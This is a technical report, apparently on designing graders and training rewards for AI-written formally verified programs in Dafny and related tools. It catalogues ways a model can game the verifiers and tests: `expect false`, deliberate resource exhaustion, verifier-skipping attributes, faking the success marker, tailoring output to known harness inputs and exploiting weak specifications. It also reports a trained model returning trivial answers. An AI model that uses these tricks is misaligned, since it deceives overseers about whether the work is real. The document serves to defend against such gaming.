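| correct result | not needed | pass |
| no result | correct result | over the limits |
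| no result, a limit reached | no result | resource failure |
| no result, no limit reached | no result | explicit abort |

A program that exceeds the limits should pass if the task never stated them. If the task did state them, the program has missed a requirement, but the grader should not count it as an attempt to cheat. Neither a missed requirement nor an attempt to cheat earns credit.

### Exhausting memory on purpose

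A model could also trigger a resource failure deliberately. In Rust, `Vec::<u8>::with_capacity(1 << 46)` requests 64 TiB, so on an ordinary machine the allocation fails and the process aborts. A list of halting constructs would not normally include anything in that line.

This trick does not save the model any proof work, because Verus assumes that the call succeeds and returns an empty vector. The model still has to prove the postcondition for whatever the function returns afterwards. For example, verification fails for a program that guesses n / 2 and requests 64 TiB if the guess is wrong, because Verus assumes that the program continues after the request and returns the wrong guess. A Dafny program that uses `expect` instead of the request does verify.

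Exhaustion does save proof work if the verifier doesn't check termination. Prusti and Creusot don't check it by default, so a square root function could call itself with the same n. The verifier assumes that the inner call satisfies the postcondition, so it concludes that the outer call does too. The compiled program would typically overflow its stack, and a grader that excused every stack overflow would give it credit. The rerun with a larger stack exposes the program because it still fails. Dafny and Verus reject the function during verification because no quantity decreases from one call to the next.

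A submission can also use resource exhaustion to hide wrong answers from tests. A submission whose proof relies on a false contract for trusted code could run out of memory on exactly the inputs where the harness would otherwise detect a wrong result. This is another reason to withhold credit when the rerun also produces no result.

### What a resource bound would cost

A grader could make a memory bound part of the specification. A bound in bytes holds only for a particular compiler, and proving one can take a lot of work, as CakeML's example proofs show. Because CakeML compiles whole programs at once, authors generally can't reuse the analysis of one function in another program.

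Automatic tools take less effort but guarantee less. In *Automatic Space Bound Analysis for Functional Programs with Garbage Collection*, Niu and Hoffmann use linear programming to derive heap bounds from a program's types. Their model assumes a perfect garbage collector that frees memory as soon as the program can no longer reach it. Gómez-Londoño and colleagues object that source-level analyses in general ignore the effects of compilation. For the stack, AdaCore's *Compile time stack requirements analysis with GCC* describes compiler extensions that help estimate a program's worst-case stack use before it runs. Leroy also considered it simpler to bound stack use directly in the compiled code, but in 2009 he regarded the problem as open for programs with recursion or function pointers.

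A grader can limit the depth of recursion instead of the number of bytes. It could freeze the clause `decreases BitLength(n)`, where `BitLength` is a ghost function that counts the binary digits of n. The recursion on n - 1 then fails verification, because 7 and 6 both have three binary digits. The recursion on n / 4 satisfies the clause, and since a million has 20 binary digits, the method can have at most 21 nested calls to itself. The clause needs little extra proof, but it does not limit recursion inside helper methods, the size of each frame or heap use.

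## Combining the checks in one grader

Proofs, source checks and test runs each miss some aborts that another of them catches. A grader can combine them in five steps:

1. **Assemble.** Insert the submission into the grader's own file and compare the parsed specification with the frozen one.
2. **Check the source.** Reject forbidden constructs, or put an assertion before each run-time check.
3. **Verify.** Run a fixed version of the verifier in its strictest mode, with options that the grader sets, and treat warnings as errors.
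4. **Compile.** Compile exactly the file that passed verification.
5. **Run.** Call the compiled program on concrete inputs and require a correct result every time.

A submission has to pass all five steps, so their order doesn't affect which submissions pass, as long as every step runs on the same file. The order does affect how long grading takes and what each result means. Comparing and scanning text takes a fraction of a second, while verification can take minutes. The verifier checks the code against whatever specification the file contains, so its result means little until the grader has confirmed that the specification is the right one.

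Inserting assertions changes the file, so the grader has to insert them before verification. According to the dafny-lang community, Dafny's compiler ignores assertions. The grader can therefore verify and compile the same modified file.

### Only a positive result counts as a pass

Any step can end without a clear answer, for example because the solver times out or the compiler crashes. The grader should accept a submission only on positive evidence of success, because a missing error message can have other causes. In their reward, Ma and colleagues give zero to a program that doesn't compile, since it produces no failed proof obligations and would otherwise earn full marks for the proof. They also count a verifier timeout as a failure and check their reading of the diagnostics against the verifier's summary line.

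Exit codes can also be misleading. Dafny's basic commands return 0 for success and 4 for verification errors. But `dafny audit`, which lists unproved assumptions in a file, returns 0 even when it finds some. A grader that ran this command and read only the exit code would accept every assumption.

The audit command would not find the empty square root in any case, because it doesn't report `expect`. The manual lists eight things that the command does report, including axioms, `assume` statements, external code with contracts and `decreases *`. When the author can't prove an `assume`, the manual even suggests changing it to an `expect`. That is good advice for a developer, who gains a run-time check, but in a grader it would replace a construct that the command reports with one that it doesn't.

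Time limits can make verdicts inconsistent, because a proof that finishes on an idle machine may time out on a busy one. Ma and colleagues name timeouts as the only source of randomness in how their environment responds to a given program. Dafny's `--resource-limit` option limits the solver's work instead of its running time, so verdicts depend less on the machine. In training, a timeout should earn neither credit nor a penalty, because a legitimate proof may be slow.

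### Dafny settings that change the verdict

Several features of Dafny let a file verify although the verifier has skipped part of it. Different steps stop different features:

| In the submission | What the verifier does | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| `{:only}` on a trivial helper | skips everything else in the file | warnings as errors |
| a method without a body | has no body to check | compilation |
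| `assume` without `{:axiom}` | accepts the condition without proof | warnings as errors, compilation |
| an `include` of another file | skips the included file by default | a ban on includes, or `--verify-included-files` |
| `{:selective_checking}` | turns most assertions into assumptions | the source check |
| `expect` | accepts the condition without proof | the source check, execution |

The `{:only}` attribute lets a programmer focus on one method while debugging. Dafny always emits a warning for it, so treating warnings as errors is enough to reject it. The manual describes no such warning for `{:selective_checking}`, and according to the manual, Dafny doesn't check whether an attribute applies to the item it's attached to. A grader should therefore allow only a short list of attributes.

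Dafny's *Releases* records that `--allow-warnings` replaced `--warn-as-error`. The new option is off by default, so warnings stop Dafny from producing an executable. A grader that pins its options also has to pin the Dafny version, because the next version may not have the same options.

The `-noCheating:1` option in Dafny's older command line makes the verifier treat all assumptions as assertions. If that includes `expect` statements, the option has the same effect as inserting an assertion before each one. The manual doesn't specify whether `expect` is included, but the grader's developers can find out by running the verifier on the empty square root with this option.

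### How Merlin-Bench grades Dafny programs

Merlin-Bench, the benchmark by Shu and colleagues, follows nearly the same order in its eight Dafny tasks. The grader supplies two modules. `Challenge` contains the data types and an abstract interface with the frozen contracts, and `ArthurHarness` contains a test with concrete values. The agent submits one file of at most 1 MiB that defines a module named `Solution`. Because the submission is a single file, not an archive, it can't include its own configuration. The agent has 600 seconds in total, including the final check.

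The grader first applies a source policy. It then joins the three modules into one file and verifies it with Dafny 4.11.0 under a 120-second limit. Warnings count as errors, and Dafny's determinism option is on, which forbids statements such as "pick any value". Once the file passes, the grader compiles it unchanged to Java with verification switched off and runs the harness under a separate 120-second limit. It accepts the submission only if the policy check passes, verification reports no errors and the output contains exactly one success marker specific to the task.

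The source policy forbids assumptions, axioms, external implementations, attributes that alter verification, `decreases *`, additional includes, input and output, and a main method written by the agent. It does not name `expect`. "Assumptions" could include `expect`, since the verifier treats it as an assumption, or could mean only `assume`. Checking the benchmark's public code would settle this.

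In Lemma F.2, Shu and colleagues state that acceptance guarantees two things. Every submitted method satisfies its contract "under Dafny's verification semantics", and the compiled program produces the required outputs on the harness's example. The first guarantee covers all inputs, but under Dafny's semantics a method that halts at an `expect` satisfies any contract. The second rules out an abort, but only on that one example. So unless the policy excludes `expect`, the lemma doesn't guarantee that the program returns on any other input. In the proof, they say that the policy excludes constructs that replace a proof obligation with an assumption, which suggests they would want `expect` excluded.

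One of the tasks shows what could happen otherwise. The method receives a list of jobs in some order and a list of pairs (u, v), each meaning that job u has to come before job v. It must return true exactly when the order respects every pair. With simplified notation, this body would verify:

```dafny
  expect forall e | e in pairs ::
    Position(order, e.0) < Position(order, e.1);
  return true;
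```

The program returns true when the order is right and halts, instead of returning false, when it is wrong. The harness would not detect this because it only tests cases where the right answer is true. For every random seed, it uses the jobs 0 to 9 in ascending order, with pairs that lead from a lower number to a higher one. In two other tasks, a table of reference counts and a memory pool, the harness performs only updates that should succeed, so a program that halted whenever it should reject an update would also pass.

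The agent also receives the harness, so it could read the exact inputs and handle only those. Keeping the test inputs secret and adding cases where the right answer is "false" or "rejected" would close both gaps.

When an `expect` fails, Dafny prints its message to standard output, and the program's author chooses that message. An author who knew the success marker could therefore print it by using it as the message of an `expect false`, even if the grader banned `print`. A grader that only searched the output for the marker would then pass the aborted run. The grader should also require the process to end normally and should keep the marker secret until the run.

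### Six submissions to the square root task

The following table shows the results of running each check separately on six submissions. A permissive contract restricts only the numbers the function returns. A must-return contract also requires the function to return a number for every permitted input.

| Submission | Source check | Verifier, permissive contract | Verifier, must-return contract | Execution |
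|---|---|---|---|---|
| `expect false` in Dafny | stops it | accepts it | accepts it | stops it on any input |
| an exit hidden in trusted code | stops it | accepts it | accepts it | stops it on any input |
| a `raise` on the first line | accepts it | accepts it | stops it | stops it on any input |
| always returns "no answer" | accepts it | accepts it | stops it | depends on the oracle |
| halts on multiples of 100 | stops it | accepts it | accepts it | depends on the inputs |
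| an honest solution | accepts it | accepts it | accepts it | accepts it |

The source check and the must-return contract together stop all five bad submissions, but neither is enough alone. Running the submissions gives the grader a second chance to catch each one, which matters because a list of forbidden constructs may have gaps.

Execution stops the function that always returns "no answer" only if the oracle compares its result with that of a reference program.

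Suppose the program that halts on multiples of 100 is a correct solution with `expect n % 100 != 0;` added at the top. Random testing would need 299 inputs for a 95% chance of catching it, but testing 0 would also catch it, and any sensible set of boundary inputs includes 0. If the program instead halts on numbers that end in 37, the usual boundary inputs don't help. No perfect square, or number one less than a perfect square, ends in 7, and the largest 32-bit value ends in 95. Only random inputs or the source check would catch this version.

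Some of these verdicts depend on the language. In Verus, the two programs that halt at an `expect` would have to panic instead, and the verifier would reject them. If the contract has no exception clause, the `raise` on the first line fails in SPARK but passes in JML. The hidden exit and the function that always returns "no answer" get the same verdicts in Dafny, Verus and SPARK.

The six programs are also a good test of the grader itself. Similarly, when Shu and colleagues build a task, their construction agent confirms that the grader accepts a reference solution and rejects invalid proofs. Repeating such a test after every verifier upgrade would reveal, for example, that a renamed option no longer has any effect.

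### A score for training

A pass/fail verdict is enough for a benchmark, but reinforcement learning works better with a score that distinguishes a nearly finished proof from a hopeless one. Ma and colleagues compute such a score in two stages.

The obligation ratio, written Ω, measures how much of the proof is done. They sort proof obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions, safety (such as array bounds), loop invariants and termination. Before training on a task, they count the obligations in each category c that the specification itself creates. Call this number N. If the verifier reports e failures in that category for a submission, the category's share is

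> r = max(0, N - e) / N

Ω is the weighted average of these shares over the categories that occur in the task. When the model writes the code as well as the proof, postconditions have weight 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. Suppose a task has four postcondition obligations and two safety obligations, and a submission proves all of them except one postcondition. The shares are 0.75 and 1, so Ω = (1 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.83.

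The counts are fixed in advance, so a model can't raise its score by adding easy obligations. For example, the loop invariant `true` is trivial to prove and adds nothing to the score.

The score then combines Ω with the results of the audit:

> score = Ω - 1 if the specification has changed - 3 if the proof check fails + 2 if the program verifies and passes the audit

The proof check is the search for unproved assumptions and similar constructs. An episode in which the model never submits anything scores -1.5.

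For the square root task, suppose the grader splits the postcondition into two clauses, r\*r <= n and n < (r+1)\*(r+1). The scores are then:

| Submission | Ω | Score |
|---|---|---|
| honest solution with a complete proof | 1 | 3 |
| honest loop without its invariant | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| `return 0;` alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| complete proof of a weakened specification | at most 1 | at most 0 |
| no submission | none | -1.5 |
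| `assume false; return 0;` | 1 | -2 |
| `expect false; return 0;`, if the audit misses it | 1 | 3 |

The verifier proves only the second clause for the genuine loop and only the first for `return 0;`, where it holds because 0 <= n. Partial credit therefore can't distinguish a real algorithm from a worthless one, and only the bonus for a complete proof can. The bonus is large for that reason, but it also makes any undetected shortcut score six times as much as genuine unfinished work.

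### Why a dishonest proof scores below silence

With `assume false`, the verifier reports every later obligation as proved, so Ω is 1. The penalty has to exceed 2.5 for the score to fall below -1.5, and Ma and colleagues chose 3.

The comparison with silence matters because the training method samples several episodes on the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose seven of eight episodes submit nothing and one submits `assume false`. If that submission scored -1, it would be above the average of about -1.44, and training would reinforce it. At -2, it is below the average of about -1.56, and training discourages it.

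The grader gives a negative score for not submitting because most submissions early in training score close to zero. Ma and colleagues found that without this penalty, models increasingly stopped submitting during the first twenty steps.

The submission for the impossible method `q` scored -3 because it lost another point for the missing method heading. A reward based on the verifier alone would have been +3.

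A model can still avoid the penalty, because each episode keeps only its best submission. The model can submit a dishonest proof, read the rejection, then submit an honest partial proof and end with the honest score. It can also run the audit without submitting. Testing the audit's limits therefore takes little more than one of the episode's 20 turns. A grader could instead deduct points for every dishonest submission, but this would also punish honest models that accidentally break the rules while learning them.

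Large penalties can also distort training. Ma and colleagues first trained a second model component to predict scores. This component learned to predict the penalties, which depend on surface features of the code, but its predictions mostly did not account for how much of the proof was done. The training reward rose while the success rate on held-out tasks fell. Their final method compares episodes directly, without a predictor.

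### Adding execution to the score

On the Dafny tasks, the environment compiles and runs a program whenever the model requests it, but the outcome doesn't affect the score. A grader could give the bonus only if the compiled program also returns a correct result on every test input.

If a verified program aborts in a test, the grader should set Ω to 0 as well as withhold the bonus, because the abort may have made the obligations provable. If the grader only withheld the bonus, the empty square root would still have Ω = 1 and would score 1, more than an honest proof with a single gap. The grader should apply the penalty of 3 only to constructs that the source check has identified, since a test may also fail because of exhausted memory or a fault in the harness.

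The extra checks would probably add little training time. For the largest model, a training step on DafnyBench takes about an hour. Updating the model takes just over half of that time, generating text takes about a third, and everything else, including all calls to the verifier, takes the rest.

### The comparison with a pass-or-fail reward

Ma and colleagues also trained a model with a binary reward, which gives 1 to a program that verifies and passes the audit and 0 to everything else. The other training settings were the same. On the 124 held-out DafnyBench tasks in which the model writes both code and proof, the results were:

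| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| none | 66.1% |
| imitation of reference solutions | 53.2% |
| binary reward | 71.0% |
| graded score | 93.5% |

The model trained with the graded score solved 28 more tasks than the one trained with the binary reward. Ma and colleagues attribute this to groups in which every episode fails. The binary reward gives all of these episodes 0, so the model learns nothing from them, while the graded score still ranks them by how much they proved.

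The audit can't account for this gain, because both rewards used it. The experiment includes no run without an audit, so it doesn't measure how much the audit helps. It also doesn't fully isolate the effect of partial credit, because the graded score penalises dishonest proofs but not honest failures, while the binary reward gives both 0.

The runs also used different proof specialists, which are separately trained models that try to complete the proofs in each submission. Each run's specialist was trained with the same kind of reward as the run itself. This difference probably explains little of the gap, since the specialists scored nearly the same on their own task of adding annotations to finished code (75.2% with the binary reward and 76.7% with the graded one).

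### Programs that exploit a weak specification

A program can pass all five steps without doing what the task's author wanted. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 618 programming problems translated into Dafny. A program that compiled and passed a check for cheating earned a reward of 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it didn't. The check compared the preconditions and postconditions with the originals and searched for `assume false` and `{:verify false}`.

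The average reward on 265 held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Given the partial credit, this means that between 53% and 58% of the programs verified. Tan then read the programs that the training run had logged for five of the problems and found that the model was exploiting the specifications. One problem, about packing cowbells, had a single postcondition:

```dafny
  ensures result >= 0
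```

The model's entire solution was `result := 0;`. It leaves the specification unchanged, contains no forbidden construct, terminates, returns normally on every input and satisfies the postcondition at run time. Tan defines the "hack rate" as the share of verified programs that alter the specification or use a forbidden construct, so this program does not count as a hack. Only a comparison with a reference program would detect it.

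In another problem, the specification contained a function that computes the area of a farm left after setting some land aside, a\*b - a - b + 1. The postcondition required the result to equal this function's value, so the model called the function. Unlike the cowbell program, this one is correct, and it returns 24 for a 5 by 7 farm. It would satisfy a user, but the model learned nothing about writing or proving programs.

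The author of a task can prevent this by declaring the function as `ghost`, so that compiled code can't call it. One Merlin-Bench task, however, asks for a list's negative numbers followed by the others, and its specification defines an ordinary function for each part. It explicitly lets the submission call both functions, so joining their results solves the task.

Five problems are too few to estimate how much of the reward came from weak specifications. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the specifications of 2,334 Dafny tasks and kept the 1,149 that seemed faithful, hard enough and not too revealing. In a new training run on these tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end. The drop from 0.581 doesn't measure the exploitation either, because the new tasks were harder, came from more sources and used a different answer format. In a later run on the filtered tasks,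 the model could read the verifier's error messages and try again up to three times. The share of verified programs rose from 9.7% to 31.1% in that run.
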